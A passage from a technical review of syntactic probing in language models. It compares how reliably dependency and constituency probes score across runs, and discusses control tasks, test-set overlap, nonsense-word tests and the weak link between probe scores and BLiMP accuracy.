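A probe that reproduced the annotation exactly would find no change. The increase in the second sentence could come from the extra word "to", given how sensitive these probes are to distance. But "he" and "ate" are adjacent, as are "him" and "eat" in the first sentence, so distance cannot explain the decrease in the third.

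Chen and Chin connect the result to phases, units of structure in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program. "He ate" forms a complete phase, which might bind the two words more closely together. Agreement between subject and verb could also explain the result, because only the third sentence has a pronoun in subject form and a verb with tense. To test this, Chen and Chin left the sentence unchanged but replaced the model's internal vector for the main verb, for example swapping "expect" for "think". In 10 of the 13 models, swaps both ways changed the distance between the embedded subject and verb in the predicted direction. Agreement in the sentence itself could not have caused this change, but Chen and Chin present phases as only one possible explanation.

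The error estimates cover variation between the 1,000 sets of test sentences, not between probe seeds. Still, both changes appeared in every model and in most layers, with a separate probe trained for each layer, so one unusual training run is unlikely to explain them.

In dependency probing, a model can therefore represent a real syntactic distinction that its score ignores or counts as an error. Chen and Chin trained their probes only on Universal Dependencies, so they do not show whether another scheme would give higher or steadier scores. To test this directly, researchers could annotate the same sentences under both schemes and train probes on the same encoder, using many seeds for each scheme.

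## Constituency and dependency compared on the same models

Most of the constituency and dependency results so far come from different encoders, so a difference in spread could be due to the encoder instead of the task. A fairer comparison scores both tasks on one encoder with a similar probe. Five studies do this, but none reports how much both scores varied between runs.

The evidence on labelling comes from Tenney and colleagues, Voita and Titov, and *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020). The evidence on parsing comes from *Parsing as Pretraining* (Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues, 2020), which covers English, and *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2023), which covers 21 languages.

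| Study | Encoders | Task | Encoder weights | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenney and colleagues | ELMo, BERT and others | Labelling | Frozen | Described only for pronouns |
| Voita and Titov | ELMo | Labelling | Frozen | Five seeds, parts of speech only |
| Pruksachatkun and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Labelling | Fine-tuned | Three per task, averages only |
| Vilares and colleagues | ELMo, BERT | Parsing | Frozen and fine-tuned | None reported |
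| Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues | mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa, two versions of CANINE | Parsing | Frozen and fine-tuned | None reported |

All these encoders date from 2018 to 2022. Every study also uses different treebanks for the two tasks, so each encoder's constituency and dependency results come from different sentences.

### Labelling on ELMo

Voita and Titov ran edge probing on ELMo and on a copy that kept ELMo's trained word vectors (layer 0) but had random matrices in the layers above. The copy's upper layers still mix information from neighbouring words, but they haven't been trained to do so. The table shows the probe's accuracy.

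| Encoder | Constituents | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, no context | 75.9 | 80.9 |
| Layer 1, random | 77.6 | 90.3 |
| Layer 1, trained | 86.4 | 94.0 |

Training the encoder adds 8.8 points for constituents and only 3.7 for dependencies. But the random encoder already gets 90.3% of dependencies right, which leaves little room for improvement. A fairer measure is the share of the random encoder's errors that the trained encoder removes:

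$$\frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{random}}}{100 - s_{\text{random}}}$$

For constituents this is 8.8/22.4, or 39%, and for dependencies 3.7/9.7, or 38%. By this measure, pretraining helps the two tasks equally.

The result depends on the baseline, however. Compared with layer 0, the trained layer 1 removes 44% of errors on constituents and 69% on dependencies. The random layer accounts for much of the difference, because it removes only 7% of layer 0's errors on constituents but 49% on dependencies. This is probably because a constituent probe already receives every word in the phrase, while a dependency probe receives only two words. Even a random network adds traces of neighbouring words to each word's vector. If the vector for "Houston" contains a trace of "to", for example, the probe can more easily predict that "Houston" is a nominal modifier of "flight".

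The scores also depend on the choice of probe. Voita and Titov trained a second, Bayesian probe to compute the variational code. On the random encoder, this probe scored almost 4 points higher than the first on constituents (81.35 against 77.6) and less than half a point lower on dependencies (89.86 against 90.3). The trained encoder's advantage shrank to 4.7 points for constituents and 2.4 for dependencies. As a share of the random encoder's errors, the advantage was again almost equal for the two tasks, at 25% and 24%. The two probes differ in design, so the changes in score do not measure seed spread.

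Codelength favours constituents. The figures below are in kilobits, for layer 1.

| Code | Constituents: random | Constituents: trained | Saving | Dependencies: random | Dependencies: trained | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 877 | 603 | 31% | 103 | 80 | 22% |
| Online | 1,081 | 570 | 47% | 106 | 74 | 30% |

The constituent codes are longer mainly because that task has nine times as many training labels. The percentages only partly correct for this, so a comparison with equal numbers of labels could give a different result.

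### Sampling error on the two test sets

The test sets also differ in size, with 190,535 constituents and 25,049 dependencies. If errors were independent, the binomial standard errors for the trained encoder would be 0.08 points for constituents and 0.15 for dependencies.

The constituent score should therefore be more precise than the dependency score, even though its accuracy is lower. If it still varies more between runs, the number of test items cannot be the reason.

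Errors within a sentence are not independent, though. If each sentence has $m$ items and the errors on any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. The constituent test set has 12,217 sentences with about 16 phrases each, and the dependency test set has 2,075 sentences with about 12 links each. In the extreme case, where the items in a sentence are all right or all wrong, the standard error rises to 0.31 points for constituents and 0.52 for dependencies, so it is still smaller for constituents.

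The order could reverse only if errors were much more strongly correlated between constituents than between dependency links. For example, if dependency errors were uncorrelated, a correlation above about 0.18 between phrase errors would be enough. Nested phrases share most of their words, so some extra correlation is plausible, but dependency links in the same sentence also share words.

This advantage comes from the corpora, not from constituency itself. Parsing studies that use the Penn Treebank for constituents have a test set of 2,416 sentences, only slightly larger than the dependency test set.

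### A collapse in dependency labelling

Only Pruksachatkun and colleagues ran both constituent and dependency labelling repeatedly on the same encoder. They trained RoBERTa-large on one of 11 intermediate tasks, such as answering questions or recognising paraphrases. They then fine-tuned a copy of the resulting model on each of 25 probing tasks, including these two. Fine-tuning changed the encoder's weights, so these are not probes in the strict sense.

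The researchers ran the whole procedure three times but published only averages, with no standard deviation or range in the tables or appendices. The first row below shows the scores without an intermediate task, and the other rows show the change from those scores.

| Intermediate task | Constituents | Dependencies | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 95.8 | 98.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
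| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.0 | −62.0 | −0.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | −0.2 | −89.7 | −97.4 |
| The other eight | −0.2 to 0.0 | −0.2 to +0.1 | −0.1 to 0.0 |

After most intermediate tasks, both syntactic scores barely changed. But dependency labelling collapsed after SocialIQA and QQP, while constituent labelling was almost unaffected.

After QQP, the average dependency score over three runs was 6.1, so all three must have failed. After SocialIQA it was 33.8, about what one normal run and two failed ones would produce. If one run reached the usual 95.8, the other two averaged 2.8, and the range was more than 90 points. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report "degenerate runs", in which a model does no better than chance, and found them more often after these two intermediate tasks. They do not say how many of the dependency runs failed.

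The larger training set for constituents doesn't explain why that task survived, because part-of-speech tagging has even more training items from the same corpus and still collapsed completely after QQP.

The 0.9-point drop for constituents after SST-2 is also ambiguous. All three runs may have lost about a point, which would mean that training on sentiment slightly harms constituent labelling. Or a single run may have lost 2.7 points, in which case the drop could be an accident of one seed.

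Ordinary probing freezes the encoder, so the encoder cannot deteriorate while the probe trains, and failures like these should be less common. They still show that dependency labelling is not always the more stable task.

### One label per word for both kinds of parsing

Sequence labelling turns either kind of tree into one label per word, so the same simple probe can predict both. Each constituency label has three parts: the relative depth of the smallest phrase containing both the word and the next one, the type of that phrase, and any phrase that the word forms alone. Arps and colleagues rebuilt their trees from predictions of these same three parts. In the simplest version, a dependency label gives the distance to the word's head, counted in words, and the relation between the two.

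| Word | Constituency label | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|
| We | level 1, S; alone: NP | +1, nsubj |
| booked | +1, VP | root |
| a | +2, NP | +1, det |
| flight | −1, NP | −2, obj |
| to | +1, PP | +1, case |
| Houston | end; alone: NP | −2, nmod |

This format removes two differences between the tasks. Both tasks have the same number of items, and neither probe has to pool the words of a phrase.

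A single mistake can still do more damage to the constituency tree, because each level depends on the ones before it. If the probe predicts +1 instead of +2 for "a", every later phrase moves up a level. The phrase "a flight to Houston" disappears, and "to Houston" attaches to the verb. In the dependency tree, predicting −4 instead of −2 for "Houston" causes the same attachment error, but every other label keeps its meaning.

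Vilares and colleagues trained a single layer on frozen vectors to predict such labels. Their dependency labels used a slightly different code, which counts only words with the same part of speech as the head.

| Frozen vectors | Constituency (F1) | Dependency (LAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| FastText, no context | 41.4 | 39.0 |
| ELMo | 69.7 | 60.3 |
| BERT | 78.2 | 63.0 |

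Probes make 68% fewer errors with BERT's vectors than with random vectors in constituency parsing, and 47% fewer in dependency parsing. Vilares and colleagues suggest that language models may learn phrases more naturally than dependencies, though they leave the question open.

Other differences between the two experiments could also explain the result. The constituency treebank has about three times as many training sentences as the dependency treebank. In the dependency test, a separate program divided the text into sentences and words, and its mistakes lowered the score. The probe also needed predicted parts of speech to work out which word each label referred to.

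The random baseline also depends on the probe. When a two-layer recurrent network replaced the single layer, random word vectors scored 80.7 on constituency, more than BERT did with the single layer. On dependencies they scored 56.5, still below BERT's 63.0. A powerful probe can therefore learn a good deal of constituency parsing from the treebank alone.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues improved on this design by comparing each encoder with a copy that had random weights. They tested 10 constituency and 13 dependency treebanks. Only Basque and Chinese appear in both sets, so they allow the closest comparison. The table gives the share of the random copy's errors that pretraining removed. A negative value means the pretrained encoder did worse than the random copy. The dependency results use an encoding that represents links as brackets.

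| Encoder | Basque: constituency | Basque: dependency | Chinese: constituency | Chinese: dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 36% | 34% | 48% | 35% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 20% | 29% | 41% | 16% |
| CANINE-S | 8% | 4% | 27% | 13% |
| CANINE-C | −5% | −5% | 10% | 2% |

In Basque, neither kind of tree has a consistent advantage. In Chinese, constituency is ahead on every encoder, but the constituency treebank has 50,734 sentences and the dependency treebank only 4,997. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues saw little effect of treebank size overall, so size may not explain the gap.

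The encoding matters about as much as the kind of tree. If the dependency labels give the distance to the head instead of brackets, mBERT's figure for Chinese falls from 35% to 23%. This 12-point drop is almost as large as the 13-point gap between constituency and dependency on the same encoder. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence that pretrained vectors favour either kind of tree. That seems right for Basque, but the Chinese results leave some room for doubt.

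### What each tree leaves out

Even if an encoder represented both trees equally well, the two probes would measure partly different things. Arps and colleagues found that the constituency trees in the Penn Treebank contain 97% of the dependency trees' groups of words, but the dependency trees contain only 54% of the constituency trees' groups. The first figure is high partly because the dependency trees come from an automatic conversion of the constituency trees.

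Some of the missing groups are verb phrases. The dependency tree has no group for "booked a flight to Houston", for example, because the subtree under "booked" also includes the subject.

These percentages imply that a perfect dependency parse, scored as a constituency parse without labels, would have an F1 of about 69 (97% precision and 54% recall). The linear probe on RoBERTa scored 82.6 even with labels counted, so it must have found many phrases that are not groups in the dependency tree.

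That does not prove that the encoder stores phrases separately from dependencies. A constituency probe might learn simple rules that rebuild some of the missing phrases from labelled links. For example, taking "booked" and everything below it except the subject gives the verb phrase "booked a flight to Houston".

Constituency labels leave out information too. In the simple label set, "We" and "a flight to Houston" are both noun phrases, and only their positions in the tree distinguish the subject from the object. Dependency labels mark the difference directly. The full Penn Treebank also marks subjects, with labels such as NP-SBJ, but Arps and colleagues removed these marks when they probed for the smallest phrase containing a given pair of words.

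### Accuracy across phenomena

Even a large review may not settle which kind of structure models handle better. Graichen and colleagues collected 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies covering 113 languages, leaving out standard benchmarks. They fitted a regression that accounted for the phenomenon, the type of model and how many digital resources each language has.

| Phenomenon | Accuracy compared with the average |
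|---|---|
| Parts of speech and other word properties | Higher |
| Agreement | Higher |
| Hierarchical structure | Lower |
| Negation and words such as "ever" | Lower |
| Argument structure | Lower |
| Other categories | No clear difference |

The review groups dependency and constituency parsing in one category, so it cannot rank them. That category does not differ clearly from the average. The data are also uneven, since one study supplied 77% of the scores for agreement.

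On the BLiMP benchmark of English sentence pairs, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that involve meaning, such as quantifiers. Probing studies, by contrast, reported recovering syntactic information about equally often for all phenomena.

In the regression, accuracy also rose by about 7 points with each step up a five-level scale of digital resources. Comparing a constituency treebank in one language with a dependency treebank in another can therefore confuse the effect of the task with that of the language.

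### What a direct test would need

*Parallel Trees* (2025) removes this problem by providing both kinds of tree for the same sentences in ten languages. In its case study, BERT's sensitivity to the two kinds of tree varied across languages and experimental settings. This agrees with the mixed results for Basque and Chinese.

To measure run-to-run spread, a researcher could take these sentences, turn both trees into one label per word, and train the same probe on one frozen encoder with many seeds. Many seeds are needed because a standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very imprecise. With three runs per task, one standard deviation has to be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, assuming normally distributed scores. With five runs the ratio has to exceed about 3, and with twenty runs about 1.6. Even if Pruksachatkun and colleagues had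 published the spread of their three runs, readers could have detected only a very large difference in spread between the tasks.

### When dependency is the safer probe

Current evidence suggests that dependency parsing is the safer choice if the encoder is frozen, the probe is small, and the question is which words are linked. DepProbe's scores for heads had a standard deviation of at most 0.35 points in five languages, and no constituency probe has passed a similarly detailed seed test. The case for dependency parsing is strongest when the alternative is a constituency probe that has to learn how to pool words, and weaker when it is a linear one that joins the vectors of neighbouring words.

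Dependency parsing is also the only option for many languages. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues knew of no constituency treebank for any low-resource language that was absent from their encoders' pretraining data, but Universal Dependencies has treebanks for several such languages.

A small spread matters most when the scores being compared are close. On ELMo, layer 1 beats layer 2 by 1.3 points on constituents and 1.2 points on dependencies. Since the gaps are almost equal, the task with the smaller spread ranks the layers more reliably. The gap between the trained and random encoders is 8.8 points on constituents but only 3.7 on dependencies, so constituent scores could vary 2.4 times as much as dependency scores and still separate these two encoders equally well.

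Dependency parsing is not clearly safer when researchers fine-tune the encoder, as the collapse on RoBERTa shows. It can also be unstable when the encoder changes. Sinha and colleagues repeated both pretraining and the choice of probe, and found standard deviations of up to 7.4 points.

Very small treebanks are another risk, because the choice of encoding can reverse the result. For Skolt Sami, which has only 200 annotated sentences, frozen mBERT scored 2.3 points below its random copy with the bracket encoding but 3.1 points above it when labels gave the distance to the head.

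A dependency probe may give similar results from run to run but measure the wrong thing if the research question is about phrases. To test whether an encoder represents "booked a flight to Houston" as a unit, a researcher needs a constituency probe, preferably a linear one trained with several seeds.

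## Why a repeatable score can still mislead about what a model knows

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher claims it does. A small spread between runs is evidence only that a probe is reliable.

A simple rule can produce the same score on every run and still give no information about a language model. Suppose a program links every word in a sentence to the next one and ignores the encoder's vectors. In "We booked a flight to Houston", it finds three of the five correct links (We–booked, a–flight and to–Houston), so UUAS is 60%. The score has a standard deviation of zero across probe seeds and pretraining seeds, but it reflects only how often English words stand next to their heads. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) uses this rule as a baseline for trained probes.

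Trained probes can have a similar weakness. Logistic regression with a penalty reaches the same weights in every run, even if those weights do little more than map words to their usual tags.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, drawn with about the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "flight" gets the adverb tag, every "flight" in the training and test data is labelled an adverb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise its tag. If a word never occurs in the training data, the probe can only guess its tag.

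For dependencies, each distinct word is randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "to" is assigned the second rule, its head in the example is "We".

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A random-encoder baseline replaces the encoder, while a control task keeps the encoder and replaces the labels. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. The last column of the table shows selectivity after they chose settings to increase it. The bilinear probe is the word-pair counterpart of a linear probe.

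| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 16.6 |
| Parts of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 6.2 |
| Heads, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

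Adding a hidden layer to the part-of-speech probe raised its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points, but raised its accuracy on the control task by more than 21. The more powerful probe could memorise far more without revealing much more about ELMo. When predicting each word's head, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on the real trees.

The two tasks' selectivities are not directly comparable, because a word has 45 possible tags but only three possible attachment rules, which may make the rules easier to memorise. Hidden layers also improved head prediction by 3 to 5 points, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe misses some of the information about trees.

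Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 97.2 on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe's higher accuracy there may come partly from identifying words. Voita and Titov's codelength also penalises memorisation but ranked the first layer higher, so the two methods lead to opposite conclusions about which layer represents parts of speech better.

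Two of the paper's tables report the accuracy of a bilinear probe for heads on the same layer with the same default settings, but one gives 89.0 and the other 89.7. This difference could be run-to-run variance, though the paper does not mention a second training run.

### How probe settings change selectivity

Selectivity depends on both the probe and the encoder, so it can change a lot while the encoder stays the same. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer of a part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The 12.1-point gain in selectivity is more than twice the 5.4-point difference between ELMo's two layers. Dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 but slightly lowered selectivity for both part-of-speech probes with hidden layers.

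Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, explain the problem by splitting a probe's expected cross-entropy loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty of the labels, and $I(T;R)$ is the information the vectors contain about them. The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from $p$, the best possible ones given the vectors. A low loss can therefore mean that the vectors are informative or that the probe fits the task well. Subtracting the loss on the real task from the loss on a control task removes the last term only if that term is the same size for both tasks. It may not be, because a smaller hidden layer can hurt memorisation much more than tagging.

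The derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the vectors. This does not hold for Hewitt and Liang's control task, because each label depends on the word and the vectors largely identify the word. That dependence is why a probe could score above 70% on random tags.

Zhu and Rudzicz compared selectivity with a control that randomises the vectors instead of the labels. They trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT in more than 10,000 configurations and averaged each over four seeds. They report that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this agreement high because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same control correlated just as weakly (0.06 to 0.18). A researcher who chose a probe by one of these criteria could easily have chosen a different probe by another.

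Despite these limits, a control task can expose a misleading score. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes with hidden layers ranked the correct colour of an object among their top ten answers at least 82% of the time on all six models. Control probes did as well or better on every model, so the high scores did not show that the vectors encoded the answer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses selectivity to compare linear and non-linear probes on newer language models. A review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as a baseline for reading probe scores.

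### Familiar items in the test data

A probe can also memorise real labels if the same words appear in both the training and test data. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* looked for such overlap in 17 datasets covering ten tasks. Its main measure is the share of test items that also occur in the training data, always with the same label. This share is 45% for constituents in OntoNotes, 38% for dependency labels in the English Web Treebank and 62% for dependency labels in the Penn Treebank.

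These figures probably also include items with several labels. Common words such as "that" have more than one part-of-speech tag in the Penn Treebank, so the 97% figure for parts of speech there is plausible only if it counts all words that occur in the training data.

The overlap also makes it hard to design a control task for constituents. If each distinct phrase had a random label, a probe could memorise labels only for phrases in its training data, and over half of the test phrases are new. Selectivity would then be high even for a probe that memorised every label in its training data.

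The researchers trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer on BERT, RoBERTa and versions of both with random weights. They then removed the familiar items from the test data and scored the probes again. The table shows accuracy for BERT with the hidden-layer probe. The scores on all items are calculated from the published scores on new items and percentage drops. In link prediction, the probe decides whether two given words are linked.

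| Task | All items: trained | All items: random | Gap | New items: trained | New items: random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent labels, OntoNotes | 79.0 | 60.4 | 18.6 | 70.6 | 49.0 | 21.6 |
| Dependency labels, Web Treebank | 86.4 | 58.1 | 28.3 | 80.6 | 42.4 | 38.1 |
| Dependency labels, Penn Treebank | 93.1 | 65.2 | 28.0 | 86.9 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Link prediction, Web Treebank | 83.7 | 76.2 | 7.4 | 79.3 | 72.7 | 6.6 |
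| Link prediction, Penn Treebank | 90.1 | 82.2 | 7.8 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 6.7 |

Removing familiar items widened the gap between trained and random BERT by 10 to 15 points for dependency labels, because the random encoder had depended more on those items. The gap grew by only 3 points for constituents, and with a linear probe it shrank from 25.5 to 24.0. The gap for link prediction shrank on both treebanks.

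The paper concludes that pretrained encoders clearly beat random ones once the biased items are removed, but for constituent and dependency labels they already did so before. Removing the items widens the gap for dependency labels, but not if the gap is measured as the share of the random encoder's errors that pretraining eliminates. That share went from 67% to 66% on the Web Treebank and from 80% to 76% on the Penn Treebank. For constituents it fell from 47% to 42%. Familiar items inflate both encoders' scores, but on these tasks they do not hide the benefit of pretraining.

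The design of the probe may explain why link prediction shows so little difference between trained and random BERT. The study averages the two words' vectors before passing them to the probe. A linear probe on this average adds up a contribution from each word, so it cannot test whether the two words fit together. On the Web Treebank it scored 69.7% with trained BERT and 66.4% with random BERT, while guessing would get about half right. A hidden layer helps, but the average still doesn't show which word is which.

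The researchers trained each probe three times, and all the scores stayed within 0.1% of their average. This figure covers constituents and dependencies together, so we can't tell from it which varied less. But these constituent probes used plain averages instead of learned pooling weights, so their repeatability fits the suspicion that learned pooling causes the instability seen elsewhere. Probes on random encoders were also repeatable, even though much of their accuracy came from familiar items.

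### Nonsense words

Even on new items, a dependency probe can predict the structure from word meanings. In "The chef chopped the onions", anyone who knows what chefs and onions are can work out who did the chopping without any grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell removed this cue by replacing words with invented ones that look English and have the right grammatical endings, as in "I povicated your briticists very much". They call these sentences Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

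They made 1,361 such words and substituted them into the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, leaving the trees unchanged. They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on both the original and the altered test sentences. The perceptron probe learns distances that produce the correct tree, and they scored it by UUAS. They scored Hewitt and Manning's structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

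The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on nonsense words. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline of context-free word vectors with position information, so it kept a large part of its advantage.

The structural probe gave a less favourable result. Its strongest simple baseline predicts the most common links for a sentence's length, without using its words. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next.

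The encoders may represent syntax despite the drop. BERT was never trained on words like "povicated", so its vectors for them may be unusual in ways that confuse a probe trained on ordinary text. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, which replaced words with other real words, English UAS fell by only 3.8 points, though with a different probe and encoder. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the probes might be at fault, and say a fair test of the encoders would also train the probes on nonsense sentences.

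The experiment implies that differences between two encoders' dependency scores in general can come from meaning as well as syntax. An encoder that scores 3 points higher in every run may only be better at representing which nouns usually go with which verbs. Ignoring labels and directions makes guessing even easier, because a five-word sentence has 125 possible trees without them and more than a billion with directions and 36 labels.

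### Probe scores and grammatical choices

If probe scores measure what models know about syntax, models with higher scores should handle grammar better. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, 7 encoder-only models and 4 encoder-decoders.

They trained three linear dependency probes on the Penn Treebank, using trees from an automatic parser. The first was the structural probe. The second, the orthogonal structural probe, replaces the structural probe's matrix with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each dimension. The third, the head-word probe, chooses a head for every word, so it also predicts the direction of each dependency. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's context-free vector from its vector at the layer being probed. They trained a structural probe and a head-word probe on every layer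 and kept the best of each. The orthogonal probe used the structural probe's best layer.

They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, "The guests who conceal every waiter" continues with either "donate" or "donates", and the model should prefer "donate". For each probe, the researchers fitted a line across the 32 models:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score}$$

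The probe score is the average UUAS or UAS on BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the slopes is significant. For the structural probe, an extra 10 points of UUAS goes with only 1.3 points of BLiMP accuracy. (Adjusted $R^2$ estimates the share of variance that the line explains, and can fall slightly below zero when the line explains nothing.)

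The researchers repeated the analysis for 13 grammatical phenomena and corrected for the number of tests. Only agreement between words like "herself" and the noun they refer to gave a significant result, and only with the structural and orthogonal probes. Most models scored close to 100% on this kind of agreement, so there was little variation to explain. Subject–verb agreement showed no significant relation with any of the three probes, although it depends directly on a link in the dependency tree.

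A control probe learned to predict how similar two words with the same part of speech are in a set of context-free vectors, a task that involves no sentence structure. Its score still predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.30, so a correlation with a single phenomenon is weak evidence that a probe measures the relevant syntax.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked individual sentences in four difficult sets of pairs, looking at whether the structural probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models. Unrelated outcomes would often match at a similar rate. For example, if the probe finds 60% of the links and the model gets 70% of the pairs right, the outcomes would match 54% of the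 time by chance (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models whose UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong.

### Could noise or a narrow range hide a relation?

Random variation in the probe scores would weaken any correlation with BLiMP. If seeds add noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ to true differences between models of $\sigma_{\text{models}}$, then

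$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{models}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{models}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}}$$

Agarwal and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the models' structural-probe scores range from roughly 65% to 80%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points across models. Even if probe seeds added a standard deviation of a full point, about three times the largest found for DepProbe, the observed correlation would be 97% of the true one. Probe seeds therefore cannot explain the weak relation.

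The choice of probe matters much more. Two dependency probes can each be repeatable and still rank the same models quite differently. Across the 32 models, the rank correlation was 0.87 between the structural and orthogonal probes, but only 0.52 between the structural and head-word probes.

The small number of models is a more serious limitation. An adjusted $R^2$ of 0.049 with 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.57. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would find a significant result only about 40% of the time. Some models also share a family, with four versions each of GPT-2 and Pythia, so they provide less evidence than 32 unrelated models would. The data therefore do not rule out a moderate relation for the structural probe.

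A narrow range of scores can also hide a relationship. Overall BLiMP accuracy varied only from about 78% to 86%. If a more diverse set of models had twice the spread in probe scores, with the same slope and scatter around the fitted line, the correlation would rise from 0.28 to about 0.50. A wider spread would not raise the correlation for the head-word probe, whose slope was zero. Accuracy varied much more on the four difficult sets, but the sentence-level comparison still showed little connection there.

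The structural probe's score was a poor predictor of a model's BLiMP accuracy, even if the two are related. Using the score to predict accuracy would reduce the typical error by only about 4% compared with always guessing the average.

The mismatch could also come from the probes' mistakes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that structural probes often fail when other words separate a subject from its verb, as they do in BLiMP's difficult agreement sentences. A model could represent the link between subject and verb in a way that the probe misses. The probabilities behind BLiMP scores also depend on word frequency and the plausibility of the sentence, not only on grammar. A disagreement between probe and BLiMP scores therefore does not by itself show which one is wrong, although Agarwal and colleagues treat targeted tests such as BLiMP as the gold standard.

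The weak relation may be a problem with tree probes more than with probing in general, because a different kind of probe can detect many of the contrasts in BLiMP. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, trained a simple probe to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using vectors from 25 models. The probe uses the direction from one group's average vector to the other's. The training sentences came from linguistics papers and a textbook, and the test sentences came from BLiMP.

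The probe beat a version with shuffled labels on 13% of BLiMP's 67 sets for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94% for Qwen3-14B. When it compared the two sentences of a pair, its accuracy ranged from 13 points below to 7 points above that of the model's own probabilities, and was relatively better on larger models. When Li and Kim trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, its average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points on any model, so it was not simply detecting improbable sentences.

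This probe was trained on grammaticality judgements, which are close to what BLiMP tests, so its task was easier than a tree probe's. It shows that the vectors contain information about grammaticality, but not that the models represent dependency trees or use them to choose between sentences.

A probe can also detect information before the model uses it in its predictions. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia-410M through pretraining with a probe that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The probe's selectivity rose fastest at around step 300, while BLiMP accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose fastest at around step 1,400. The probe eventually reached 93% accuracy, but a baseline given only the last word before the verb reached 85%. From the probe's score alone, a researcher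 could have concluded that the model had learned agreement well before its predictions showed it.

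## Criteria for choosing a linguistic task as a probe

A linguistic task works well as a probe if its score barely changes across repeated runs of the same experiment but changes when the encoder contains different information. Researchers can check both properties in a pilot study before the main comparison.

### How the Holmes benchmark checks its datasets

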